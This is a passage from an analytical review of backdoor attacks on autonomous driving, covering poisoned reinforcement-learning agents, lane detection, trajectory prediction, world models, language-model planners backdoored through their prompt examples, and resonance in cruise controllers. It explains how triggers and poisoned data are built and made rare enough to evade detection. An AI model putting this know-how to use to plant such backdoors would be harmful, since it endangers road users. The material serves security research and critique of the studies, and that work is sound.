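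Wang, Javed and colleagues regard *Stop-and-Go* as a stronger version of the older attacks on observations, arguing that its victim doesn't interact with the other vehicles. This seems only partly right. The agent has no opponent, but its braking affects the cars behind it, and the gap that forms part of the trigger depends on both drivers.

### When nobody set the trigger

A backdoored car may meet the chosen state by chance and crash where a clean car would have braked. The backdoor caused that crash, even though no one was attacking the car at the time.

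The formal definitions treat accidental triggers differently. The definition in *Stop-and-Go* has separate criteria for triggers and all other inputs, so an accidental trigger doesn't count against the backdoored agent's performance in normal use. Kiourti and colleagues compare the total reward of the clean and backdoored agents in the environment without the trigger. If "without the trigger" means ordinary traffic with no attacker in it, crashes caused by accidental triggers count as part of clean performance, as they should for anyone deciding whether the car is safe.

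Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, who reused the lava grid, measured clean performance differently, on 1,000 episodes selected to contain no trigger. This test measures how well the agent behaves when the trigger is absent, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

A 1% tolerance for lost reward would be too loose even if the measure of clean performance included accidental triggers. If a drive with an accidentally triggered crash loses half of its reward on average, a 1% loss allows a crash in one drive out of 50. Any car maker would notice that, and investigators comparing the crashes might recognise the state that preceded them. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore needs a much rarer trigger than the usual measure of clean performance implies.

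### When the state is only roughly right

A driver will rarely hit the chosen values exactly. *Stop-and-Go* spread its training samples around a central state, and its simulated attacker came only fairly close to that state. The table compares the two insurance attacks that Wang and colleagues describe in enough detail. Negative accelerations mean braking, and the last row is calculated assuming the attacker's car keeps its speed.

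| | One lane | Two lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from the central state | 12% | 24% |
| Acceleration the attacker planted | 0.66 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² |
| Acceleration the agent produced | 0.78 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² |
| Clean agent's response | −2.98 m/s² | −0.98 m/s² |
| Response needed to avoid a crash | −0.71 m/s² | −0.95 m/s² |

On two lanes, the agent hardly accelerated in response to the trigger, but the attack still succeeded because the backdoor only had to stop the agent from braking. The agent was about 2 metres behind the attacker and closing at about 2 metres per second, so it would have crashed in about a second if it had done nothing.

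If a backdoor also responds to states close to its trigger, an attacker doesn't have to drive precisely, because even a weakened response may be enough in a state that is already dangerous. But the attacker then can't fully control how rare the trigger is. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* reports a backdoor meant to make a car react only when two others passed it at 60 miles per hour. The car reacted at speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour, and adding counterexamples at other speeds didn't fix this.

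### When the weakness was already there

The driver may instead be exploiting a weakness in a car whose training nobody tampered with, as in the adversarial driving described earlier. Wang, Javed and colleagues adapted such an attack to train a losing policy.

Some methods for finding backdoors don't distinguish planted backdoors from other weaknesses. *Plan2Cleanse* counts any sequence of an opponent's actions as a trigger if it leads to a low return for the agent. This suits an owner who wants to prevent crashes, whatever their origin. But it can't show that somebody planted the weakness, which would matter in a dispute with the contractor who trained the agent.

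Wang and colleagues ran a clean agent in the same traffic for comparison. The result was clear on one lane, where the clean agent braked about four times as hard as it needed to. On two lanes, its initial braking was only 0.03 m/s² more than the minimum, assuming that it met the same state. A slightly different clean agent might have crashed there too, and a fraudster might have made a human driver crash in the same way. With so little margin, one clean agent that brakes in time is weak evidence that a backdoor caused the other agent's crash. An investigator would need to test several independently trained clean agents and see how many hit the car ahead.

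## Triggers made of manoeuvres over time

An attacker wants a trigger that is easy to bring about but almost never occurs in ordinary traffic. These aims conflict less when the trigger is a sequence of traffic states rather than a single one, because each step can be simple to perform even if the whole sequence hardly ever happens by accident.

The probability of a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ is

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

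where each term after the first is the probability of a step given the steps before it. Suppose that in a tenth of all moments, a car is a suitable distance ahead in the lane to the right. One in 200 of these cars moves in front of the ego vehicle within the next second, and one in 100 of those goes back again within two seconds. The whole manoeuvre then begins in one moment out of 200,000, although any competent driver could perform it on purpose.

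An attacker who adds a step to a trigger sequence makes it much rarer only if drivers seldom take that step next, such as leaving a lane just after entering it. A car that was 40 metres ahead a second ago is probably still about 40 metres ahead, so requiring both positions barely makes the trigger rarer.

### Why the agent needs memory

A policy without memory responds the same way whenever it receives the same observation. At the end of this manoeuvre, the agent observes a car ahead in the lane to the right, which is common on a highway. Without memory, it can't distinguish a car that has just swerved in and out from one that has been there for a minute.

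This makes the backdoor hard to learn. Under Yu and Liu's rewards, a crash earns 2.5 after the trigger and costs 1.2 at any other time. If one in 100 of the moments with a car in that position followed a trigger, a crash would earn on average

0.01 × 2.5 − 0.99 × 1.2 = −1.16

and the agent would learn to drive on. The attacker could stage the trigger more often in training until crashing paid off, but the agent would then crash in ordinary traffic too.

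A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, solves this problem, and giving the agent several recent observations at once can too. Either way, the agent needs information going back to the start of the trigger.

In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested such triggers on an agent that assigns incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud computing system. The attacker poses as a customer and submits a series of jobs that differ from one another by prescribed amounts, so no single job reveals the pattern. In training, the researchers replaced the reward r with 1 − r for three to seven steps after the last job in the series, so the agent learned to make bad assignments for a short time and then return to normal.

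The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average, though any drop in performance counted as a success. The trigger with an if-then-else condition was the hardest to learn, and the network learned it better with more neurons or LSTM layers, so an agent's memory limits how complex a trigger it can learn.

### A car that cuts in and out

Yu and Liu then applied the idea to driving. Their trigger combines conditions on the attacking car's position relative to the ego vehicle with a short series of commands for the attacker to follow. In the first highway trigger, the attacker starts ahead in the lane to the right, moves in front of the ego vehicle, cruises for one step, and returns to the right lane while slowing down.

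The starting gap can lie anywhere within a 30-metre range. The speed conditions that follow apply only to the attacker's car, whereas *Stop-and-Go* also required the ego vehicle to be travelling at the right speed. Here the attacker must still match each required speed to within half a metre per second, and the ego vehicle must stay in its lane.

During training, each drive had a 30% chance of including an attack. The simulator looked for an ordinary vehicle in a suitable position with enough room to manoeuvre, drove it through the sequence, and then released it. For a limited number of steps afterwards, the agent received a substitute reward,

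r = 2.5 × crash + 0.4 × (60 − gap) / 60

where crash is 1 if the ego vehicle has crashed and 0 otherwise, and any gap to the car in front above 60 metres counts as 60.

The gap term guides the agent toward a collision before it has ever crashed. Narrowing the gap from 45 metres to 15 raises this term from 0.1 to 0.3 but lowers the designer's reward. Yu and Liu chose the weights so that the substitute rewards would resemble genuine ones, although the reward of 2.5 for a crash stands out. They didn't specify a target action, so the agent had to learn for itself how to crash.

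They also had to train the agent on runs of consecutive steps from its stored experience, because drawing individual steps at random would have destroyed the order that defines the trigger. They kept triggers to ten steps or fewer because recurrent networks retain information poorly over longer sequences.

Besides the highway, the experiments covered a roundabout and a two-way road where the agent overtakes slower cars by using the oncoming lane. In the overtaking scenario, the attacker's car is two ahead of the ego vehicle, with an uninvolved car between them. When the attacker speeds up, cruises and brakes, the ego vehicle hits the uninvolved car. On a real road, that car might hide the attacker's car from the ego vehicle's sensors.

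Some of these manoeuvres would be difficult or conspicuous in real cars. Yu and Liu's description of the roundabout trigger implies that a step lasts about a second. If so, their second highway trigger requires the attacker to gain at least 7.5 metres per second in one second, which very few road cars could do at highway speed. The overtaking trigger requires the attacker to lose at least 7.6 metres per second in one second, which amounts to emergency braking. The first highway trigger requires only firm braking.

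### Recurrence and attention

Yu and Liu compared a recurrent network, a network that used attention, and a network of their own design that combined attention with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Attention scores how relevant each surrounding vehicle is to the ego vehicle and weights the information about it accordingly. If three vehicles have scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, the standard formula gives the first vehicle 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each.

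The table shows how often each backdoored agent crashed within the set time after the trigger. The figures in brackets are the collision rates for whole drives without the trigger.

| Network | First highway trigger | Second highway trigger | Overtaking | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 4% (7%) | 5% (6%) | 0% (0%) | 31% (36%) |
| Recurrence only | 39% (16%) | 33% (18%) | 64% (16%) | 79% (54%) |
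| Both | 100% (4%) | 100% (2%) | 100% (4%) | 98.5% (24%) |

The agent with only attention shows no sign of having learned the backdoor. The agent with only recurrence learned it partly, perhaps because it had trouble following one car's movements among several. The agent with both learned it almost perfectly. BACKDOORL left open whether a driving agent could recognise one vehicle's movements among many. This result partly answers that question, since the agent with both could do so with up to six other vehicles in its observation.

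The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of combining the two mechanisms. The clean agents with only one mechanism were still improving after 10,000 training drives on the highway, while the combined agent had levelled off, so slower learning may explain part of the difference. The combined network also receives the agent's previous action and reward as inputs.

### How dangerous the manoeuvre is by itself

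Yu and Liu's results don't include a clean agent facing the same manoeuvres, the comparison that any environment trigger needs. (Oscillating manoeuvres can disturb even untampered cruise controllers, which the next section covers.)

The attention-only agent provides a rough comparison, since it faced the same manoeuvres without having learned the backdoor. On the highway, it drove about as fast as the combined agent but crashed after only 4% or 5% of triggers, so the backdoor probably caused nearly all of the combined agent's crashes there. The overtaking results don't support the same conclusion, because the attention-only agent hardly ever overtook.

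The 98.5% success rate at the roundabout calls for more caution because agents also crashed there without the trigger. The backdoored agent did so in 24% of drives, and a clean agent with the same network crashed in 20%. These rates cover whole drives, which averaged about 35 seconds for the clean agent, while triggered crashes came about 1.8 seconds after the trigger. If accidental crashes were spread evenly over 35 seconds, about 7% of ten-second periods would contain one.

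The attention-only agent crashed after 31% of roundabout triggers, so the manoeuvre may be dangerous in itself. The backdoor added between 67 and 91 percentage points to the crash rate, depending on which baseline is fairer. The effect is large, but nobody would deploy an agent that crashes in a quarter of its drives, and a more competent agent might respond differently.

The clean collision rates are uncertain. Yu and Liu say they averaged their clean agents' results over 40 drives, but a collision rate of 6% is impossible with 40 drives, though possible with 50. With 50 drives, a rate of 4% means two crashes, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. Their finding that the backdoor changed the combined agent's return by at most 3.1% therefore doesn't rule out a substantial change in safety.

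A later journal version, *A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports that clean performance changes by less than 1% and that the attack succeeds more than 98% of the time. *BLAST* (2025) uses similar triggers against teams of cooperating agents. The attacker poisons one agent, which learns to mislead its teammates. The paper names connected vehicles as a possible application.

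### Two cars passing at once

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of two attacking cars as the trigger. In the simplest pattern, the cars pass the ego vehicle on both sides at the same time. In another, one car passes while the other overtakes and moves in front. In the most complicated, one car, ahead and to the left of the ego vehicle, brakes suddenly while the other overtakes.

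The trigger pattern is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen, because writing out coordinates for every car at every moment would be tedious. Temporal logic has operators such as "eventually" and "always". For example, a specification might use "eventually" to require that car A enter one small area at some point between the third and fourth seconds, and that car B enter another during the same period.

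Software then scores how well a set of trajectories meets the specification. In the usual scheme, an "eventually" condition gets the score of its best moment, an "always" condition gets the score of its worst, and two conditions joined by "and" get the lower of their scores. Suppose car A gets 0.4 metres inside its area, scoring 0.4, and car B never gets closer than 3 metres to its own, scoring −3. The combined score is −3, which is below zero, so the pair doesn't count as a trigger. Chen and colleagues ran rule-based cars in a simulator and kept changing their starting positions and speeds until every car scored above zero.

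They collected recordings of the ego vehicle in this traffic, replaced its action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and gave the new action a high reward. These recordings made up 10% of the training data. Their attacker works for an outside firm that annotates driving data. The attacker doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the developer uses, but must be able to alter actions and rewards, which someone hired to label vehicles normally couldn't do.

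Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with tasks labelled easy, medium and hard. They describe the agents as end-to-end, although the simulator supplies ready-made measurements, such as distances to surrounding vehicles, instead of raw sensor data. Their tables are inconsistent about which results belong to the medium task and which to the hard one, so the easy task's results are the most reliable.

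On that task, a clean agent trained with the COptiDICE algorithm had an average return of 388. The backdoored version had a return of 368 without the trigger and reached its destination in all 100 drives. When two cars passed it at once, it turned left, its return fell to 8, and it never reached its destination. Most of the reward comes from moving forward, so a return of 8 means the car made almost no progress.

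When the target action was sudden braking, the same trigger again made every drive fail, with an average return of 35. However, a drive counts as a failure whenever the car doesn't reach its destination, even if it just stopped, so we can't tell from these figures how often braking led to a collision.

### Near misses

At first, the agent also reacted to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger. An agent trained to turn left when two cars passed would also turn left when only one passed. The two situations look similar to the agent, and the poisoned data did little to teach it that the second car mattered.

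Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding near misses to the training data. In these recordings, the surrounding cars did something similar to the trigger but the ego vehicle drove normally. They used as many near misses as triggers and chose trajectories that scored −15 or lower.

On the easy task, this cut the failure rate in near-miss traffic from 100% to 0% and raised the average return there from about 9 to 368. The real trigger still made every drive fail. For the pattern in which one car passes and the other overtakes, false activation fell from 89% to 0%. The near-miss test also helps show that the backdoor caused the failures, because the same agent coped with very similar traffic when the pattern was incomplete.

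The 0% may not hold in other scenarios, however. For the test, Chen and colleagues recreated the scenarios that had produced the near misses, apparently the same ones they used in training, so the agent may have learned only those cases. Its response to trajectories scoring between −15 and 0 is also unknown, because training did not include them as either triggers or near misses.

Training on near misses that more closely resemble the trigger can weaken the backdoor. When the researchers raised the threshold from −15 to −10, the share of triggered drives that ended in failure dropped from 100% to 91% for two cars passing at once, and from 90% to 79% for the braking and overtaking pattern. At the higher threshold, the agent had to distinguish nearly identical situations that called for opposite actions. An attacker who wants fewer accidental activations may have to accept a less reliable trigger.

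### Did these agents need memory?

MetaDrive gives the agent the distances to surrounding vehicles but not their speeds, which may explain the earlier finding that the backdoor responded to passing speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour. An agent could estimate the speeds only if it could compare distances from more than one moment.

Chen and colleagues chose COptiDICE because of its results in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). That benchmark uses ordinary networks with two hidden layers for every method except the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which receives a window of recent steps. If Chen and colleagues used the same networks, most of their agents had no memory. Such an agent could recognise a car on each side but couldn't tell how fast the cars were passing, so it would have learned to respond to a single state instead of the sequence the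 attacker defined.

This would also explain why the pattern with a braking car was harder to learn, since one set of distances doesn't show whether a car has just braked. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the more complex coordination between the two cars. An experiment that varied only the agent's memory could distinguish between these explanations.

CDT, the only method that uses recent history, was less vulnerable than COptiDICE. On the easy task, it failed in 73% of triggered drives and 15% of untriggered ones. Chen and colleagues suspect CDT is less vulnerable because it chooses its actions partly at random, so it sometimes avoids the target action.

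Memory therefore makes an agent vulnerable to backdoors whose triggers exist only as a sequence. An agent without memory can still respond to a trigger in a single state, as in *Stop-and-Go*. Removing memory would also make the agent drive worse. In Yu and Liu's clean tests, the agent with both attention and memory had an average return of 14.5 on the highway, compared with 13.7 for attention alone. It crashed in 20% of roundabout drives, compared with 38% for attention alone.

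### Where the attack was weak

The braking-car trigger made 90% of drives fail on the easy task when the target action was a left turn, and 81% when the target action was braking. With the left-turn target, the average return was 131, compared with 8 when the trigger was two cars passing at once. Success also fell as Chen and colleagues added more attacking cars without poisoning more of the data.

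The attack's success also depended on the learning algorithm. On the easy task, the triggered failure rates were 100% for COptiDICE, 90% for behavioural cloning and 69% for BCQ, another offline algorithm, although Chen and colleagues write that the failure rate across their three algorithms rose from zero to nearly 100%. Behavioural cloning already failed in 33% of drives without the trigger. Poisoning had reduced its untriggered return from 211 to 95, which any developer with a clean agent for comparison would notice.

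In the results labelled hard, the agent trained by behavioural cloning failed in 35% of drives without the trigger and 31% with it. With 100 drives in each condition, this difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the trigger made this agent fail more often. The mix-up over labels doesn't affect this conclusion, because both figures come from the same row of the table.

Chen and colleagues tested only offline algorithms but claim that poisoning has equivalent effects when an agent learns by interacting with its environment. This seems doubtful, because such an agent could try the target action after the trigger and actually crash, which would work against the falsified rewards.

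### How often the trigger occurs by chance

Chen and colleagues found the 0.130% rate reported earlier by searching for cars in middle lanes where vehicles appeared about 50 feet (15 metres) ahead on both sides at the same time. They conclude that the pattern is uncommon in daily driving.

The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 50,000 records and would represent only 65 occurrences even if every record had been a separate passing event. The true number was probably much smaller.

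Even taken at face value, the rate is far too high for a backdoor to stay hidden in a large fleet. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each passed 100 times a day, is passed 36.5 million times a year. To cause no more than one accidental trigger a year on average, the pattern would have to occur in at most one in 36.5 million passes, about 47,000 times less often than Chen and colleagues found.

In principle, an attacker could make accidental activation a million times rarer by adding three steps to the sequence, each with a 1% chance of following by accident. But Chen and colleagues' more complicated triggers worked less well, and Yu and Liu had to keep theirs short because the network's memory was limited. Yu and Liu's cut-in-and-out manoeuvre may already be much rarer than two cars passing at once, but they didn't measure how often it occurs in real traffic.

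## Which layers of the driving system are most exposed

An attacker could plant a backdoor in any part of the driving stack that learns from data. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning backdoors are most effective in prediction and planning, and other deep learning backdoors in perception. They cite no source for this and do not test it. They also don't define "effective", which matters because a backdoor might work more often in one layer and do more harm in another.

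None of the studies covered here compares the layers directly. A fair test would use one driving stack, poison the same share of each layer's training data in turn, and count crashes in the same traffic with and without the backdoor. Instead, researchers have measured the effects of attacks on lane detection in degrees, on trajectory prediction in metres, and on cruise control in crashes, and these measures cannot be converted into one another.

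Researchers disagree about which layer some attacks belong to. Burbano and colleagues count the traffic-smoothing car in *Stop-and-Go* as an example of planning and decision-making, while Demontis and colleagues appear to list the same attack under "controller". Either label fits because the agent chooses an acceleration based on vehicle speeds and the gap between vehicles. Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks on driving tasks, with ten assigned to end-to-end driving and only one to planning. The planning attack is not a backdoor because it alters rewards in training so that the car always takes a different route.

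### The argument for planning

Planning is arguably the most exposed layer. It is well suited to reinforcement learning, and *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes decision-making as the layer that developers train by imitation or reinforcement learning. A planner has to respond to other drivers, so an attacker can trigger a backdoor from a nearby car. Its output is a manoeuvre, so a wrong output can move the car directly into danger. Planning errors can also accumulate, since one bad lane change may leave the car with no good options a few seconds later.

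Each of these points has a weakness. Researchers have found reinforcement learning backdoors in planning partly because they looked for them there. Cao and colleagues also cite work that uses reinforcement learning to recognise the road, but none of the backdoor studies covered here attacks such a system. Layers other than planning also respond to other drivers, as the studies of prediction and cruise control below show.

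A rule-based check may block a backdoored planner's manoeuvre before the car carries it out. A rule against accelerating toward a close vehicle would probably have stopped the insurance attack in *Stop-and-Go*. But such rules usually depend on perception. If a backdoored lane detector falsely reports a bend to the left, a rule that keeps the car in its lane will steer it left. These checks may therefore protect better against a backdoored planner than against backdoored perception.

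Losses can accumulate outside planning too, since a faulty lane detector can repeat its mistake in every frame. A planner also makes new decisions many times a second, so it has a chance to recover from a brief error.

### Lane detection

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that find lane boundaries in camera images. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement beside the lane. They assumed that the attacker supplies or annotates the training data but doesn't know which kind of network the developer will train.

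In the simpler version, the attacker adds the cones to some images and marks the lane boundaries as bending the wrong way. Someone checking the annotations might notice this, so the researchers also designed a version in which the images look normal and the annotations look correct. Training software shrinks images to a standard size, so the attacker changes selected pixels in a picture of a right-hand bend to make the shrunken copy show a left-hand bend with cones. The annotation still describes a right-hand bend, so the network learns to associate the cones with the wrong direction.

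The researchers measured the angle between the true direction of the lane and the direction the network detected. With the simpler attack, the four backdoored networks were off by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees when the cones were present. Clean networks were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on images with the cones, so the backdoor caused nearly all the error. For three of the networks, poisoning 20 of the 3,626 training images worked almost as well as poisoning 100. A car that drove 10 metres forward on a heading 20 degrees off would end up about 3.6 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

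Han and colleagues also tested the attack on two real vehicles. One, a small unmanned ground vehicle, mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. The attackers had tampered only with the lane detector, but its error still changed how the vehicle drove. Han and colleagues report these tests as examples, without a success rate. The tests are still stronger physical evidence than exists for the reinforcement learning backdoors described earlier, which researchers had tested only in simulation or on small robots.

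### Predicting where other cars will go

Burbano and colleagues group prediction with planning in their claim about reinforcement learning, but the prediction backdoor they cite attacks models that learn from recorded examples without rewards (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*).

These models receive two seconds of a nearby car's positions and a map of the lanes, and predict the car's path over the next three or six seconds. The trigger is a small change to the path the nearby car has just driven, one that a real car could make. In the poisoned data, the attacker pairs the altered path with a false future path, such as a turn toward the automated car. To hide the mismatch, the attacker also bends the lanes on the map until the false path appears to follow the road.

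The attack counts as successful when the trigger makes the backdoored model's error at least a metre larger than a clean model's. Several reinforcement learning studies lack this comparison with a clean model. Success rates ranged from 74% to 93%. In one of the most successful cases, a model's average error was 0.66 metres before poisoning. After poisoning, it was 0.75 metres in normal traffic and 3.67 metres with the trigger.

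Poisoning roughly doubled the average error of one of the models in normal traffic, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable, but a developer with a clean model for comparison would probably see this increase.

The finding that more attacking cars strengthen the attack is also unreliable. The researchers tested up to four attacking cars and, in a separate experiment, poisoned up to half of the data. Apart from the shared starting point, the 12 success rates reported for each experiment are identical to two decimal places, so at least one set is almost certainly a mistake.

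The study also tests only the prediction, without a planner to act on it. Two predictions with the same error in metres could have different consequences. A false prediction that a car will swerve toward the ego vehicle might cause needless braking, while a false prediction that it will stay in its lane might cause a collision. A planner would also receive a new prediction moments later, which might correct the first.

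### World models that feed the planner

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) did include a planner. It attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. Planning software can use the network's internal representation of the predicted scene to choose waypoints, the points the car should pass through.

The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. To poison the data, the researchers inserted the rider into four consecutive frames and left the next four unaltered, without the rider. The network therefore learns to predict that the rider will disappear. The frames it learns to predict are all real, so an inspector who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

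The researchers then trained the planner on unaltered recordings of human driving, using the representation from the backdoored world model. The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four frames the network received. In the poisoned model, 5% of the training data was poisoned.

| Result with the rider present | Clean world model | Backdoored world model |
|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
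| Planner continues when it should give way | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same test | 12.5% | 86.2% |

In about 93% of the cases where the backdoored model erased the rider, the plan was also unsafe. This fits the explanation that the planner acted on a false prediction of a clear road. It also shows that a backdoor can affect the planner even when nobody altered the planner's training data.

The size of the effect is less certain. An appendix lists 28 test windows for the attack, but a rate of 92.5% is impossible with 28 tests, so it is unclear how many the researchers ran. They also compared planned paths with recordings instead of letting the car drive, so they could not count collisions. Under one description of the measure, a plan is unsafe if its path continues forward by at least 1.0, presumably metres. A car braking from 30 kilometres per hour would travel farther than that before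 stopping, so even a plan to brake could be counted as unsafe. The large gap between the clean and backdoored models is therefore better evidence than the 90.3% alone.

The trigger was not very precise either. A rider in blue caused the combined failure in 24.6% of tests, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. If that happened on real roads, cars with this backdoor would sometimes ignore riders unconnected to an attack. Delivery riders in yellow helmets are also common in some cities, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer trigger.

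### Language models as planners

A large language model can plan by writing a short program that tells the vehicle or robot what to do. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned a few of the worked examples in such a model's prompt. A trigger word in a later request makes the model write a defective program, and the defect takes effect only when the vehicle or robot sees a particular object.

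The attack reportedly worked on real vehicles as well as on robot tasks. Unlike most of the backdoors discussed earlier, it involves no rewards and need not change the model's weights. If the tampering is confined to the prompt, retraining the model would not help, but replacing the poisoned examples should. A developer would also have to check any programs the model had already written.

### A planted resonance in the control layer

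The control layer often relies on simple formulas instead of neural networks. Burbano and colleagues attacked two standard designs. One, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, computes its command u from the error e, such as the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead:

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ Σ eT + K_d Δe/T

Here T is the time between measurements, Σ adds up the errors so far, and Δe is the change in error since the last measurement. The three constants determine how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The other design, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), multiplies several measured errors by constants chosen to balance accuracy against control effort.

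Engineers sometimes let software calculate these constants from recorded driving, which gives an attacker data to poison. The aim is to make the controller resonate. A child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's natural rhythm, and a controlled car can likewise amplify some rhythms more than others. If a disturbance varies as a sine wave of frequency ω, then

G(ω) = size of the response / size of the disturbance

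once the motion has settled. The attacker alters the data to make the largest value of G as high as possible. Each alteration has to be small, and only part of the data may change. The controller must also remain stable, because a car that began to oscillate by itself would fail ordinary tests.

In the cruise control experiments, run in the CARLA simulator, an attacker drove ahead of an uninvolved car, and the victim followed that car. The attacker sped up and slowed down in the chosen rhythm. The middle car had a clean cruise controller but still copied enough of the oscillation to pass it on. The victim amplified the oscillation and hit the middle car, while the attacker drove away undamaged.

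In the lane-keeping experiments, patches on the road disturbed the victim's estimate of the lane centre at regular intervals, and the researchers measured how far the car crossed the lane boundary as a share of the car's width. The table shows both sets of results.

| Controller | Crash rate, accelerations of 0.5 to 3 m/s² | Crash rate, 3.5 to 5 m/s² | Lane encroachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean PID | 0% | 0% | 0% |
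| Backdoored PID | 33% | 100% | 62% |
| Clean LQR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoored LQR | 78% | 100% | 43% |

The clean cruise controllers faced the same manoeuvres without crashing, which is good evidence that the backdoor caused the crashes. The zeros for clean lane-keeping controllers are weaker evidence. Burbano and colleagues tested the backdoored car with a disturbance chosen to make a clean car just touch the lane boundary, so the clean result had to be zero. Distance from the lane centre is a fairer comparison. Clean cars strayed about 0.76 metres, while backdoored cars strayed about 2.05 metres with PID and 1.65 metres with LQR.

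The strength of the resonance seems to explain the differences between the controllers. In cruise control, the largest amplification was about 1.5 for the backdoored PID controller and 5.2 for LQR, and LQR crashed more often at gentle accelerations. In lane-keeping, PID had the stronger resonance (2.5, compared with 1.9 for LQR) and strayed farther.

A manoeuvre can be conspicuous even if the acceleration is gentle. In an example from Burbano and colleagues, each cycle lasted about 11 seconds and the acceleration peaked at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the acceleration followed a sine wave, the attacker's speed would have varied by about 33 kilometres per hour. With a peak of 5 metres per second squared, it would have varied by about 65 kilometres per hour, which other drivers would surely notice. The victim in this example hit the middle car at a relative speed of about 19 kilometres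 per hour.

The attack can still work if the attacker drives imperfectly. Moderate random variations in acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes, and about 60% of the crashes still occurred with larger variations. The lane-keeping trigger may be harder to use because the researchers assumed a constant speed, and a faster car would meet the patches in a quicker rhythm.

The cruise control attack also worked on small robots travelling at 1 metre per second. The backdoored robot crashed in half of the tests when the attacker varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them when the variation was 0.5 or 0.75. The clean robot never crashed.

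These results weaken the argument that planning is especially exposed. A cruise controller also responds to other drivers, its errors directly affect the throttle and brakes, and the effect of each cycle adds to the last. But this attack works only if software derives the controller's constants from data that the attacker can reach. An engineer can also calculate how a simple controller responds to different rhythms, which is much harder with a neural planner. The next section covers the defences that Burbano and colleagues propose, which are based on limiting this response.

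### Differences within planning

Researchers have studied some planning jobs much more than others. The table shows results described earlier for reinforcement learning agents.

| Job | Backdoor study | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Route choice | None found | – |
| Behavioural decisions | Yu and Liu | Crashes after 98.5% to 100% of triggers |
| Speed control | Wang and colleagues, *Stop-and-Go* | Crashes in all 20 single-lane simulations |
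| End-to-end driving | Chen and colleagues | No drive reached its destination on the easy task with the most effective attack |

The evidence is strongest for speed control, because Wang and colleagues ran a clean agent in the same traffic and Yu and Liu did not. Speed control also seems easier to attack, since a driver in front of the victim can change its inputs just by braking. A backdoor in lane changes or overtaking could cause a wider range of accidents, but the attacker may need more room and more complicated movements.

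For route choice, *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, though it does not use a backdoor. The attacker's car carries a screen on its back and drives in front of a victim car controlled by an untampered end-to-end driving agent. Patterns on the screen made the victim take wrong turns until it reached a place the attacker had chosen. In simulation, this worked for 34 of 39 pairs of original and altered routes.

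The attacker had to watch the victim and keep changing the pattern, because the victim's repeated replanning could return it to the original route. Sun and colleagues diverted the car through a series of local driving decisions, without attacking the software that chose its route. A backdoor in that software would probably need a different kind of trigger, such as a false traffic report, because the positions of nearby cars hardly affect which roads to take. Such an attack could take the passenger to the wrong place while the car obeyed every traffic rule, so a study that counted only crashes would miss it.

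The question of which layer is most exposed is less meaningful in end-to-end driving. Demontis and colleagues point out that changing the input can corrupt perception and planning at once, and that an error that begins in perception may become visible only when the car moves. An end-to-end agent could therefore be vulnerable both to patches in the camera image and to manoeuvres by other cars. There is little direct evidence on the risk from manoeuvres, because Chen and colleagues' agent did not process raw sensor data.

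### Reinforcement learning in driving products

The argument for planning also depends on whether real cars use reinforcement learning for it. Demontis and colleagues state that companies such as Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning in their automated cars, but they do not say which decisions it controls. A remark in an academic survey is also weak evidence about a company's private software, so the role of reinforcement learning in these cars' planning is unconfirmed. Technical documents from the companies would be much better evidence.

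Other layers have more specific links to real products. Han and colleagues report that Baidu's Apollo system and openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, used the same general types of lane detection that the team attacked. Burbano and colleagues cite documentation on PID and LQR controllers from Apollo and Autoware, an open-source driving system. These links show that the attacked methods exist outside research simulators, but not that the products contain backdoors or tune their controllers from data that an attacker could poison.

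How a company uses reinforcement learning would also affect the risk. If it trained the whole planner this way, an attacker with access to the training could use many of the methods described earlier. If it trained the planner on human driving first and used reinforcement learning only to refine it, the attacker could poison either stage. The second stage might be harder to exploit, since Ma and colleagues had limited success adding backdoors to robotics agents that were already trained. If the company used reinforcement learning only to control other vehicles in a simulator, the learned policy would not run in the car, but it could still corrupt the planner's training.

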